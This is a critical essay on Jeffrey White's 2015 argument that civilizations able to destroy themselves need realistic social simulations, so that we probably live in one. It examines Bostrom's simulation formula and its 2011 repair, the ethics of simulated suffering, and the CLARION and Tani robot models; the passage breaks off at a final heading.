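# Jeffrey White on simulation, self-extinction and the task of philosophy

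## Bostrom's simulation argument and the essay that answers it

In *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, the philosopher Jeffrey White (2015) argues that a civilization able to destroy itself will probably need large, realistic simulations of its own societies to survive. He infers that we probably live in such a simulation, built to solve problems like ours. On this view, philosophy should help set the standards for building and judging simulations.

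The essay appeared online in the journal *AI & Society* in October 2015 and in print in May 2016. White had completed a doctorate at the University of Missouri in 2006, with a dissertation on conscience, and was working at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. White later held posts at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and at Jun Tani's robotics laboratory in Okinawa, whose robots already appear in the essay, and has been an editor at *AI & Society* since 2022.

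White's essay is a reply to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. White accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning about simulations but disagrees about why anyone would run them.

### How the simulation argument works

In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that later generations will have enormous computing power and use a little of it to run detailed simulations of their forebears. If the simulated people are conscious and there are a great many simulations, then most minds like ours may belong to simulated people rather than to the original biological ones. Bostrom calls a civilization's simulation of its own past, with conscious inhabitants, an ancestor simulation. The civilizations that could run them are "post-human", meaning that they have acquired most of the technology that physical law and the available materials and energy allow. White calls a civilization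 like ours, which can destroy itself but has not yet reached that stage, "pre-post-human". White also calls the two stages level 1 (ours) and level 2 (post-human).

The argument needs one assumption from the philosophy of mind, which Bostrom calls substrate-independence. It holds that consciousness does not require carbon-based nerve cells, and that a computer carrying out the right processes would have experiences too. Bostrom assumes only a modest form of this, that a program would be conscious if it reproduced the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to the individual synapse. Someone who thinks no computer could be conscious can reject the argument at this point, and White devotes a good part of the essay to readers with that doubt.

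Bostrom then estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, while a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the higher figure, one such machine could simulate that entire history in about a millionth of a second. These estimates are rough, but the margin is wide enough that errors of several orders of magnitude would not matter.

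The estimate covers brains and leaves out most of the universe, because simulators would only have to compute what their subjects might notice. They could omit the inside of the Earth and fill in the view through an electron microscope only when somebody looked. If a subject did spot an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Bostrom's simulators may therefore have to deceive their subjects to some extent, if only to save computation. This is a difficulty for White, who argues that realistic simulations have no use for deceit.

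From these materials Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become post-human.
2. Almost no post-human civilizations are interested in running a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, and so, almost certainly, do we.

White quotes a later wording of the first proposition, on which the human species "is very likely to go extinct" before the post-human stage, and reads it as a statement about self-extinction, in which a civilization causes its own end. Bostrom agrees that this is perhaps the most natural interpretation, and gives the example of self-replicating nanoscale machines designed to destroy life. But he also allows for less dramatic failures, in which a civilization might stay near our level of technology for a very long time, or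 collapse and leave primitive societies behind indefinitely. White says little about these slower failures and mostly treats the choice as one between becoming post-human and dying out.

The second proposition is more demanding than it looks because it requires nearly all advanced civilizations either to ban ancestor simulations effectively or to lose interest so completely that hardly any individual with the means still wants to run one.

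The link between the three is a formula for the fraction of people who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N_I) / (f_p × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_p is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become post-human.
- f_I is the fraction of post-human civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations.
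- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.

The 1 in the denominator stands for the single real history that every civilization has, whether or not it simulates anything. Bostrom begins with a longer version of the formula that includes H, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes post-human, but H multiplies every term and so cancels out.

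Suppose that 10% of civilizations become post-human, 10% of those run simulations, and each of these runs 1,000 simulated histories, all as populous as a real one. That gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 simulated histories for each real one, so the fraction of people who are simulated is 10/11, or about 91%. Out of 100 civilizations, for example, ten become post-human and one of those ten runs simulations, so there are 1,000 simulated histories and 100 real ones.

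If the one simulating civilization runs a million simulations instead, the fraction rises to 99.99%. To bring it back to a half, f_p × f_I would have to be as low as one in a million. Bostrom thinks N_I could be far larger than a million, so he says that either f_p or f_I must be close to zero if most people like us are not simulated.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that any particular person is. If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing in your own experience indicates which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should also be x. He illustrates this with a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effects. If you know that 30% of the population carries it, and you have not been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry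 it.

None of this establishes the third proposition on its own. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over all three. Replying to a critic in *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) wrote, "I believe that we are probably not simulated." In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gave the idea a "substantial probability" but declined to name a number.

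White thinks the argument supports more than this, writing that it "purports to demonstrate the probability" that we exist in a simulation and concluding that we must accept the third proposition. White reasons that some civilizations may escape extinction, that the interested ones among them will create limitless simulations, and that simulated worlds will therefore far outnumber natural ones. This is partly right, since a large enough N_I can make up for a very small f_p. But the formula requires the actual fraction of civilizations that survive, which can't be inferred from the possibility that some do. White in effect assumes that the first two propositions are false, which Bostrom leaves open. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, lists White among the philosophers who treat the simulation hypothesis as "somewhat probable", which Harris glosses as about 20%. This understates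 White's view, since the essay ends by calling the hypothesis a certainty.

### The 2011 repair

Cancelling H turned out to be a mistake. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki pointed out that the formula works only if civilizations that run simulations have had, on average, about as many people before the post-human stage as civilizations that do not. An ancestor simulation covers only that earlier period. If the civilizations that run simulations pass through it quickly, their simulations will be numerous, but each will contain few people.

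They illustrate the problem with a universe of two civilizations. The first contains 1,000 billion people and dies out. The second becomes post-human after only one billion people have lived, and then runs 100 simulations of its past. Since half the civilizations become post-human and each of those runs 100 simulations, the formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated as 50/51, or 98%. But there are 100 billion simulated people and 1,001 billion real ones, so the actual fraction is only about 9%.

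Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs and think either is enough. The first adds an assumption that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they allow, for example, a factor of up to a million. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. If that is typical of civilizations that go on to simulate, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion people each to violate the assumption. A steady world population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many people, and a species like ours would probably die out or become post-human well before then.

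The second repair uses what we know about our place in history, close to the beginning of the computer age, instead of comparing whole populations. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine ranking everyone by how near their birth fell to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. However long a history lasts, at most one person in it can hold rank one billion, for example. A person who holds that rank should therefore consider what share of its holders are simulated. If both civilizations in the example above built such a processor, there are 100 simulated holders and two real ones, so the share is again 98%. The repair depends on our having no further information that marks us out as unsimulated, and Bostrom and Kulczycki know of none.

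Both versions have problems. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, restated them in formal logic and found that the worked proof of the first repair does not use the assumption stated in the text. With that assumption, and with 99% as the standard for "very likely" and "almost certainly", the proof works only if a "significant number" of ancestor simulations means about a trillion per civilization. By Bostrom's estimates, a single planet-sized computer could run that many in under two weeks, so capacity is not the obstacle. But the second proposition then becomes that hardly any civilization cares to run a trillion simulations of its past, which is much easier to believe than that hardly any cares to run a few thousand.

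White's brief summary of the repair does not match the text. According to White, the original conclusion stands so long as simulating worlds are not "unduly outnumbered by non-simulating worlds". But the 2003 formula already accounted for outnumbered worlds through f_p and f_I. It did not account for how many people live in each world. In the example of two civilizations, there is one world of each kind, and the formula still fails.

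This slip matters because White's own conclusion rests on the same kind of count. White makes the likelihood that we are simulated proportional to the ratio of simulated to non-simulating civilizations. But that ratio gives a person's odds of being simulated only if the civilizations contain comparable numbers of people like us, and White does not say why they should. The second repair could fill the gap if the simulations White has in mind contain people at our stage of history. White presumably thinks they do, since their purpose is to get a civilization like ours past its most dangerous period.

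### Carrying on as normal

Bostrom thinks people who come to believe the third proposition should do very little in response. In the 2003 paper, he argues that the proposition, properly understood, should not make us "go crazy" or stop us from planning for tomorrow. He adds that empirical study of the world we see is still the best guide to how our simulators have set it up. His advice in 2025 is much the same. He tells people to brush their teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to other people and animals.

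White suspects that this does not take our simulated condition "seriously enough". His worry is partly moral. The word "simulation" suggests that life and justice matter only "as if", and a person who believed that might decide that other people's suffering doesn't matter. White has in mind the moral nihilism of Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Bostrom sees the danger and answers that what we have taken for good remains good. White agrees that nihilism does not follow, but he wants a positive reason for commitment, whereas Bostrom offers permission to continue.

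The worry also concerns the future. Bostrom mentions that simulating a post-human civilization might take too much computing power. If so, the simulators would probably switch us off just as we were about to become post-human. White reasonably calls this troubling, since people who believed it would have some excuse for giving up on the long term, despite Bostrom's advice about tomorrow.

Bostrom's calm depends on how little we know about the simulators. He says the hypothesis would have much richer implications if we learned more about post-human motives. White, in effect, replies that we already know something about those motives, because we can look at why people today are trying to build realistic simulations of societies. The two disagree mainly about whether these present-day motives are good evidence about the simulators.

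White first distinguishes simulations from the brain in a vat, the sceptical scenario in which a deceiver feeds false experiences to a disembodied brain. The essay then discusses the motives behind realistic simulations, computer models of people and societies, and robots that may show how a machine could have something like consciousness. In the second half, which is about politics and war, White argues that a pre-post-human civilization probably needs such simulations to become post-human and stay so. White amends Bostrom's second proposition accordingly and affirms the third.

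## Whether we live in a simulation built to solve problems

The idea that we live in a simulation resembles the older idea that each of us might be a brain in a vat. Philosophers have several arguments against the older idea, and if those arguments also work against the simulation idea, White's case fails at the start.

### Brains in vats

The best-known argument is Hilary Putnam's, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). As White presents it, the point of putting a brain in a vat is to fool it. A brain that could think of itself as being in a vat would defeat that purpose, so anyone who can think this is not in a vat.

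According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, Putnam imagines a world that came about at random, with no deceiver, and contains only brains, a vat and the computers that stimulate the brains. His argument is about what words refer to. If a Martian who had never had contact with trees saw a blob of paint that happened to look like one, the Martian's mental picture would not be of a tree, because trees had no part in causing it. In the same way, a brain that has always been in a vat has had contact only with the computer's signals. Its word "vat" refers at most to something in those signals, and the brain is not inside that. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false. The thought is also false for people who are not in vats, so nobody can think it truly.

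Philosophers still dispute what this argument proves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*. But an answer about the deceiver's motives does not address it. White might do better to say that simulated people can build simulations of their own, which gives their word "simulation" something to refer to. That would still leave open whether the word also refers to the computer that runs their world.

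White next cites Michael Huemer, who thinks the sceptic starts from a mistaken view of perception. On that view, we are directly aware only of our own experiences, so being a brain in a vat and living in an ordinary world are rival explanations of them. Huemer holds that we perceive objects directly. I can then keep believing that I have two hands until I find a reason to doubt it, and the possibility that I am a brain in a vat isn't one. This argument is less effective against simulations, because Bostrom does offer a reason for doubt in his estimate of how many simulated people there could be.

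Graeme Forbes suggested that the sceptic could get round Putnam by claiming only that we are "relevantly like" brains in vats, cut off from our world as such a brain is from its own. David Davies replied that this weaker claim is just as destructive, because people in that condition would have no real understanding of their universe, and so no reliable evidence about whether they were in a simulation. White concludes from this that we should reject the comparison, since nothing we know directly supports it.

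White's general reply is that these objections assume a deceiver. We have no evidence of scientists who want to delude us, but plenty of evidence of people who build simulations to learn from them. White draws on Jon Cogburn and Mark Silcox, who defend the value of virtual reality. Deceit would serve no purpose in a flight simulator or a video game. A good flight simulator teaches a pilot to fly, and the pilot picks up true beliefs about flying. A video game lets a player try many courses of events from one starting point, while a novel offers only one.

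The comparison is limited, though, because pilots enter a flight simulator from outside and know what it is. If we live in a simulation, we are more like the characters in a game, and the benefits of being honest with a player do not show that anyone would be honest with the characters.

### Birch on trusting physics

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, aimed directly at Bostrom. He identified three claims that cannot all be true:

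- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computation. Bostrom needs this to show that post-human civilizations could run huge numbers of simulations.
- We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that our hands are physically real. Bostrom needs this for his indifference principle, which applies only to people who cannot tell which group they belong to.
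- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

If Bostrom gives up the claim that we lack evidence about ourselves, we can use that evidence, and it favours our being real. If he gives up the evidence about computing, he can no longer show that simulations would be numerous. He could claim only that either we are simulated, or our physics is right and one of his three propositions holds. Birch answers with a variation on Bostrom's DNA example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on the figure. Unless you already know whether you are a carrier, you don't know whether to believe the figure, so you can't use it to decide how confident to be that you are one.

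Bostrom must then explain how we could know more about planet-sized computers than about our own hands. One suggestion is that a simulated computer cannot outperform the machine that runs it, so the computers we see set a minimum for the power of the real ones. But simulators could make somebody believe in a powerful computer without building one, by simulating that person's experiences. Birch accepts that the argument would work if we had reason to think simulated people's experience was as good a guide to the limits of computation as real people's. He finds no such reason, since simulators might mislead the people they simulate about the laws of physics.

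White argues that people who build realistic simulations want them to be useful, and that a false model is not useful. This is the kind of reason Birch asks for, but it is weaker than White supposes. White takes Birch to be worried about builders who mislead on purpose, but a builder interested only in politics might simplify the physics and mislead everyone in the simulation by accident. The argument is also somewhat circular, because White infers the builders' honesty from what people do in this world, which would be a poor guide to the builders if they were dishonest.

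White could answer that a simulation meant to show whether a civilization survives its own technology has to represent that technology fairly accurately, including the computers. That seems reasonable only if we already accept that our simulation has this purpose.

### Shutdown and the third option

Bostrom suggests only conditionally, in a parenthesis about simulations within simulations, that the simulators might switch us off before we become post-human. If simulated civilizations run simulations too, the computers at the bottom must supply the computing power for all of them. He adds that if this demand made shutdown likely, our best hope would be that his second proposition is true and hardly anyone runs ancestor simulations.

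White treats the cost as a fixed limit, not a hypothetical one. On that reading, either we remain at level 1, alternating between war and armistice until we destroy ourselves, or we advance and the simulators switch us off.

White's alternative is that we live in a simulation of a possible future. An ancestor simulation recreates the past, and White compares one built for amusement to a forgotten, polluted aquarium. A civilization in danger would want to simulate the future to see which choices lead to survival. The most useful simulation for it would be one whose inhabitants became post-human, so the builders would have good reason to let them. White expects the builders to switch off a simulation only once its inhabitants are certain to make themselves extinct.

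This gives the builders a motive to devote computing power to the simulation, but it does not reduce the amount required. If simulating a post-human civilization takes more computing power than the builders have, they cannot do it, however much they want the result.

White also thinks we can find out what our simulation is for. An efficient simulation contains only as much complexity as its purpose requires, so its inhabitants should look for that purpose in whatever is both most demanding and most compelling. For us, White says, that is solving problems, and the pleasure of discovery grips us like an addictive drug. It would make little sense to use computing power on generations of geniuses thinking about cosmology and political economy if the answers didn't matter. White concludes that we are here to solve our most pressing problems, which are threats to civilization such as nuclear war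 over Ukraine or the melted reactor cores at Fukushima.

I would expect an unsimulated species to find threats to its survival difficult and absorbing too, so this is not evidence that we are simulated.

If we knew that we were in an efficient simulation, our hardest problems might be a clue to its purpose, but cosmology would be as good a candidate as peace for the problem it was built to solve. Bostrom is more cautious. In his reply to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which Schwitzgebel published as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), he said that one should be "diffident but not necessarily completely despairing" about working out the simulators' motives.

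### The probability argument

White never sets the argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction is:

1. A civilization able to destroy itself probably needs large, psychologically realistic simulations of societies to become post-human and to stay so.
2. Some civilizations do become post-human.
3. Nearly all of these therefore run such simulations, and with post-human computers they run enormous numbers.
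4. Many of the simulations contain conscious people in circumstances like ours.
5. Simulated people like us therefore far outnumber unsimulated ones.
6. We have no evidence that we are among the unsimulated.
7. We therefore almost certainly live in a simulation, probably one built to solve problems like ours.

In Bostrom's formula, the need for simulations raises f_I, the fraction of post-human civilizations that run them, almost to 1. But the formula counts only simulations with conscious inhabitants, and this need doesn't guarantee that many civilizations survive. The table starts from the earlier example and changes these assumptions. Each civilization that simulates runs 1,000 simulations.

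| Assumptions | Simulated histories per real one | Fraction of people simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of civilizations survive and 10% of those simulate | 10 | 10/11, about 91% |
| 10% survive and all of them simulate | 100 | 100/101, about 99% |
| 10% survive and all simulate, but only one simulation in 1,000 has conscious inhabitants | 0.1 | 0.1/1.1, about 9% |
| 10% survive and all simulate, but no simulation has conscious inhabitants | 0 | 0 |
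| One in a million survives and all of those simulate, with conscious inhabitants | 0.001 | about 0.1% |

White can answer the last case by saying that a post-human civilization would run far more than 1,000 simulations. But a larger number doesn't help his argument if all the simulations are policy models with no conscious beings in them.

### Whether useful simulations would contain people

White's own account of good models makes this a serious problem. White writes that simulations are "less" than reality "for a reason", and that the best ones leave out whatever the question does not require. A government that wants to know whether a treaty will hold needs to predict what people will do, but it may not need the people in its model to feel anything. Harris sees no obvious reason why a civilization couldn't get the strategic benefits of complex simulations from ones that need fewer resources,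 with shorter histories and no conscious beings.

In the Sentience Institute report *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) discusses uses of simulation very close to those White has in mind. Researchers might, for example, simulate many variations of the 21st century and count how often nuclear war breaks out. Saad points out that a model of nuclear winter could help survivors recover whether or not its inhabitants were conscious. Even if simulated minds came to outnumber humans, he would expect most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds.

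White's best answer is that making a simulation realistic may also make its citizens conscious. He thinks consciousness is roughly what it feels like to be in error and to correct it. If so, simulated citizens who made plans, found themselves mistaken and adjusted as people do would be conscious, whether or not the builders wanted them to be. Saad takes accidental consciousness seriously. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues over the next century. If they do, he thinks there is about a 40% chance that we will run thousands of them without believing that they contain conscious minds. White's conclusion therefore depends as much on a theory of consciousness as on anything about war or politics.

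### The builders and what they have told us

White is inconsistent about who builds the simulations. In one place, White says they "most likely originate from a pre-post-human civilization like ours", but in another, White asks us to suppose that a post-human civilization built our world to solve its own most urgent problems. A pre-post-human civilization has a motive to build simulations because it is in danger, but it lacks the computers, and by the time it becomes post-human and has them, it has already survived the danger.

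White can reply that a civilization has to work to remain post-human and would keep using the tools that got it there. Perhaps the simulators are still as desperate for solutions as we are. This reply explains why a post-human civilization might keep running simulations, but not why it would simulate a world at level 1. Such a world would be a possible future for it only if it feared falling back to that level.

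The builders' silence is also awkward for White, who says that hiding a simulation's purpose from its inhabitants would not serve that purpose. Harris gives a reason to think it would, since evidence of simulation would change how the inhabitants behave and so make the simulation less valuable. White could say that silence is not deceit, and that the builders have left us able to work out the truth. In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that every civilization, including the real one, probably goes through a stage of wondering whether it is simulated, so simulators would expect their creations to do the same. But if real civilizations wonder about it too, our wondering is no evidence that we are simulated.

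At the end of the essay, White calls "our own felt commitment to a lasting peace" the clearest direct evidence imaginable and makes the probability that we are simulated proportional to it. The sensible idea here is that we are one example of a civilization at level 1, so if we want to use simulations to secure peace, others may want to as well. Bostrom makes a similar inference, arguing that if we went on to run ancestor simulations, that would be strong evidence against his first two propositions. Harris doubts even this, because running them would also be evidence against our living in a simulation whose builders prevent further simulations.

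A wish for peace is weaker evidence than a working simulation. It may be some evidence of what other civilizations want, but it is very little evidence of how many survive. White's own examples, which include a plan to spend a trillion dollars on American nuclear weapons over 30 years, are not encouraging about survival.

### Whether anything could excuse Dresden

If White is right, the simulation's builders chose to run a world that includes the bombing of Dresden. White says there is "no excuse for Dresden but one", which is that it forces the biggest questions and the hardest problems on us. Our solutions might save the builders' world and many others, so White thinks our lives could be even more meaningful than theirs.

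This excuse works only if the builders had no gentler way to learn the same thing. If models without conscious inhabitants would have been enough, the suffering was unnecessary. If the inhabitants had to be conscious, the simulations are hard to reconcile with White's own standards. Following the philosopher John Kultgen, White wants to secure peace by "acceptable means", which should ideally be non-violent, non-coercive and cooperative, and counts even simulated nuclear war among them. Simulated war is easy to accept if nobody in the simulation feels anything, but White's conclusion requires simulations full of people like us, and nobody in Dresden agreed to take part. The argument also relies on a large number of simulations to make its conclusion probable, and each one adds to the suffering.

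White makes a similar complaint against a god who would let all this happen and then send a rescue at the last minute, and it is hard to see why builders who never send one should be judged less harshly. The strongest defence White could offer is that the builders are desperate. If they face extinction and simulation is the only way to learn how to avoid it, they must weigh simulated suffering against the loss of everything. This defence suits a civilization in mortal danger much better than a secure post-human one.

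Bostrom considered whether advanced civilizations might all come to reject ancestor simulations because of the suffering in them. He thought it unclear that creating a human race would be wrong, since we tend to value our own existence greatly. Unlike White's defence, which depends on whether the suffering is useful to somebody else, this one depends on whether the simulated lives are good overall.

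Saad suggests that testing something in a simulation could be ethically better than testing it in reality if the simulation reduces risks to the outside world, spares the participants suffering or allows them to consent. A simulated Dresden could meet only the first of these conditions. He also warns that simulations run for research could themselves be catastrophes. Saad does not cite White's essay, although both see simulations as a way to avoid disaster.

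Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that we should not run experiments to test whether we live in an ancestor simulation. If our simulators want to know how their history might have gone, they could have reason to end the simulation once such a discovery had changed its course. Running our own ancestor simulations would also be risky, because it might overload the computers that run our world or lead their owners to shut us down as a precaution.

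Harris builds on this to defend Bostrom's second proposition. No civilization can be sure that it is not simulated, so one careful enough to survive would avoid creating conscious simulations. This is nearly the opposite of White's view that civilizations survive because they simulate. Harris cites White but does not discuss that view. One could reply from it that a civilization that expected to destroy itself without simulations might reasonably accept some risk of termination. Even so, if models without conscious inhabitants worked, it would have good reason to prefer them, since they would need fewer resources and nobody inside them could start running simulations too.

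## Modelling people and societies to prevent self-extinction

White advises us to model our own societies and use the models to choose a future. This advice could be sensible even if no one is simulating us, and it could work with models whose inhabitants feel nothing.

### Self-extinction as a failure of coordination

White is concerned about nuclear war, Fukushima and a permanent armed truce, but not misaligned AI. In the essay, he discusses computers mainly as tools and mentions autonomous weapons only in a footnote.

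No single government can remove these dangers. Disarmament requires rivals to act together, and White thinks dealing with Fukushima might take many generations of engineering and public support. He finds it hard to imagine nine billion people making the necessary changes voluntarily. A government could try to impose them, but force on that scale means war, which is one of the dangers.

People therefore have to cooperate willingly, and White thinks they need to see where each course leads and what it would require of them. They can't experiment with a real nuclear war, but they can simulate one openly and as often as necessary, then compare the results before they commit themselves. White imagines citizens first agreeing on a future and then working out a social contract to reach it.

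This is a decent case that simulations would help. White's claim that a civilization like ours probably needs them has less support. White dismisses the hope of surviving by luck, comparing it to a suicidal man who slips on the same wet patch every day before he can jump from his balcony. But the essay hardly considers ordinary diplomacy informed by ordinary science. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, guided by models of the atmosphere but with none of their citizens' minds. White could fairly reply that replacing refrigerants is much easier than giving up nuclear weapons.

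### Kultgen, Wilson and Aristotle

Kultgen, who thought a stable peace was urgently needed, made the call for "acceptable means" in 2006, writing for a group called Concerned Philosophers for Peace. White himself made the connection from that call to simulation.

White also draws on the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued in *Consilience* (1998) that the sciences should form a single body of knowledge. An ecological problem is also an economic and a political one. If economists respond with a financial measure, they may cause trouble elsewhere, which other specialists then try to fix with measures of their own. White calls this "a cascade of error". A model that joined the sciences could show the side effects of a measure before anyone adopted it.

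White bases the person who would use such a model on the statesman in Aristotle's *Politics*. In White's version, the statesman measures wealth in opportunities and tries to improve everyone's chances of living well, so that citizens can create further opportunities for one another. White thinks a large simulation would suit this job because it could show each citizen how they might contribute to a solution and benefit from it. The statesman would not use deceit, since Aristotle ranks deceivers among the worst rulers.

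White's Aristotle is more egalitarian than the historical one, who defended slavery. Aristotle also opens the *Politics* by denying that running a state is just running a large household, whereas White treats economics, the art of household management, as the statesman's science. White can adopt the ideal without the rest of Aristotle's politics, but he then needs to defend it independently.

### CLARION and the invisible hand

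Much of White's evidence that realistic models of society are possible comes from the cognitive scientist Ron Sun. Sun's program CLARION models an individual mind, and researchers can combine many of these models to simulate a group.

CLARION has two levels. On the lower level, a neural network learns skills by practice, much as a person learns to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. When the network has picked up a regularity, the program extracts an explicit rule and stores it in symbols on the upper level. The rule then guides what the agent does. Because the rules are in symbols, agents can also teach them to one another.

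Suppose a simulated fisher catches more in years when the fleet has left one bay alone. The lower level adjusts first, and the fisher starts to avoid the bay. The upper level then forms the rule "leave the bay alone every other year", which the fisher can propose to the rest of the fleet. White values this because each agent learns from its own experience and can add something the group didn't know.

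The agents' motives also have two levels. Sun gives them eleven social drives, including drives to belong, to imitate others and to see people treated fairly. An agent forms explicit goals from these drives and the situation, and agents who share goals can form coalitions. White compares this to Thomas Jefferson putting a goal that others could act on into words in the Declaration of Independence.

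White also credits Sun with using CLARION to address a dispute about Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests can end up serving everyone's. In White's account, Sun simulated selfish habits that benefited society, "effectively confirming" the usual reading of Smith. White's source is Sun's *Individual action and collective function* (2001), which is only three pages long. In the abstract, Sun asks how social structures affect agents that learn together, and whether learning together helps or hinders cooperation. The abstract contains nothing about Smith or a simulation and looks much more like a research agenda than a result. Even a successful simulation would show only that self-interest can benefit everyone under the conditions the programmer chose.

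### Robots that correct their predictions

Jun Tani, then White's colleague at KAIST, builds models without a separate level of symbols. In *Self-Organization and Compositionality in Cognitive Brains*, Tani (2014) describes combining symbols above with analogue processing below as the conventional approach. His own networks use the same kind of continuous neural activity throughout, but some units change quickly and others slowly. The fast units handle movement from moment to moment, while the slow ones keep track of the task as a whole.

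The network constantly predicts what the robot will sense next. As long as the predictions are correct, the robot runs on habit, and Tani describes it as acting unconsciously, like a person making coffee without thinking. When a prediction fails, the error forces a change in the robot's higher-level intention. Tani places consciousness in this effortful correction, which is where White gets his view that consciousness is what it feels like to be in error.

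In *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, Yamashita and Tani (2012) tested a network of this kind on a humanoid robot about 50 cm tall. The robot had to move a block up and down three times if it was on the left, or backward and forward three times if it was on the right. An experimenter switched the block's position without warning. The network had 30 fast units and 10 slow ones, which changed about ten times more slowly. Two more units represented the robot's "intention", meaning its current task. When the experimenter moved the block, prediction errors built up, the program adjusted the intention units to reduce them, and the robot changed task.

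Yamashita and Tani then added random noise to the connections between the fast and slow units and ran 30 trials at each noise level. With mild noise the robot still behaved normally, but prediction errors spiked without any outside cause and sometimes switched the intention units. With severe noise the robot froze in one posture or repeated the same action over and over. Yamashita and Tani compare the errors under mild noise to a patient's feeling that something is wrong or that an outside force controls their actions, and the freezing and repetition to the behaviour of people with severe schizophrenia.

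*Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders*, a later review, credits the experiment with exploring a network-wide disturbance in a real environment, which is difficult with other models. But the link to patients' experience is an analogy. Yamashita and Tani measured no patients, and they caution that a model without physiological detail supports conclusions only at an abstract level. They also chose the values of the intention units for each task during training, so an "intention" here is a pair of numbers that selects a routine. White's claim that the model makes abnormal consciousness "accessible" goes well beyond this.

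White also cites a robot that can either act on its predictions or react to events. In a related experiment, Murata, Yamashita and colleagues placed two robots face to face (*Learning to generate proactive and reactive behavior*, 2014). One, controlled by a person, moved an object left or right with equal probability, and the other learned to reach for it. The second robot's network predicted what the robot would sense next and how uncertain that prediction was. The uncertainty rose sharply just before the object moved and fell once the direction was clear. The robot reacted to its senses when the uncertainty was high and acted on its predictions when the uncertainty was low.

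Tani (2014), in *Studies on a Novel Neuro-dynamic Model for Prediction Learning*, gives the learning rule for networks of this type. It amounts to minimizing the following cost at each step:

cost = (prediction − outcome)² / 2v + ½ ln(2πv)

Here v is the network's predicted variance, or roughly its estimate of the squared error. If the prediction is wrong by 0.5, the first term is 0.5 when v is 0.25, but 12.5 when v is 0.01. The same mistake therefore produces a much larger first term when the network is confident, meaning that v is small. The second term grows with v, which stops the network from predicting large errors everywhere.

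In one test, Tani trained a small network on sequences that repeated a 0, then a 1, then a digit that was 0 or 1 at random. Under one training condition, the network predicted an average of 0.5 for the random digit, with a variance of 0.25, the correct values for a fair coin. When Tani allowed the network's starting states to vary more widely during training, it instead produced random-looking digits through deterministic chaos, and its predicted error was close to zero. Both versions imitated the sequences, but only the first correctly represented the third digit as random. A model of a society can likewise reproduce what people do and still misrepresent why they do it.

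None of these experiments shows that a robot felt anything. The researchers recorded movements, prediction errors and network activity, all of which could have been the same if the robot had no experiences. White proposes comparing more realistic models with people's reports of their experience. That could show that error correction accompanies consciousness in humans, but it would not show that every machine that corrects its errors is conscious. White writes of the human condition that the robots "are this condition only in less complex ways". *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure* (White and Tani, 2017) later distinguished simulated consciousness from formal consciousness, which the earlier essay does not do.

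### A platform for public policy

The policy proposal does not require conscious robots. In *The role of robotics and AI in technologically mediated human evolution*, White (2019) suggests joining existing models into a platform that would show governments the likely effects of their choices. It would combine CLARION and Tani's networks with Luís Pereira's models of how cooperation evolves among simple simulated agents. In Pereira's models, groups do better when members can recognize one another's intentions, apologize and forgive.

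White mentions a policy that slows industry to reduce pollution and eventually raises the standard of living. On the proposed platform, researchers might use Pereira's models to test whether people would keep cooperating under the policy over many generations. They would use CLARION to examine the rules individuals would have to adopt and how people might reconcile those rules with their existing beliefs, and Tani's networks to estimate the stress of the change. They would then feed these results back into the higher levels and adjust the policy.

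To connect the levels, White uses the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep surprise low. Dealing with surprise takes energy. White hopes this will allow a single account of the burden a policy places on both people and their environment. But White gives no formula for converting a robot's prediction error into a worker's stress or a forest's loss, so the three models have no common unit.

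It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the platform worked. White follows Sun in suggesting that past successes of the separate models could help validate the whole. This is too optimistic, because a network may predict arm movements well and an evolutionary model may explain apologies without the combination being able to forecast the effects of a treaty. White's paper is a proposal and does not compare any of the platform's forecasts with real events.

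More realistic minds may not help much either. In the 2015 essay, White complains that social scientists have been slow to join Sun's programme because they explain events without reference to individual psychology. They sometimes have good reason to explain events this way. A rumour may spread through one group and die out in another whose members are just as gullible, because people in the first group have more contact with one another. A model that gets these connections right could forecast better than one that gets them wrong, even if its people are less realistic.

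### The expected arms race

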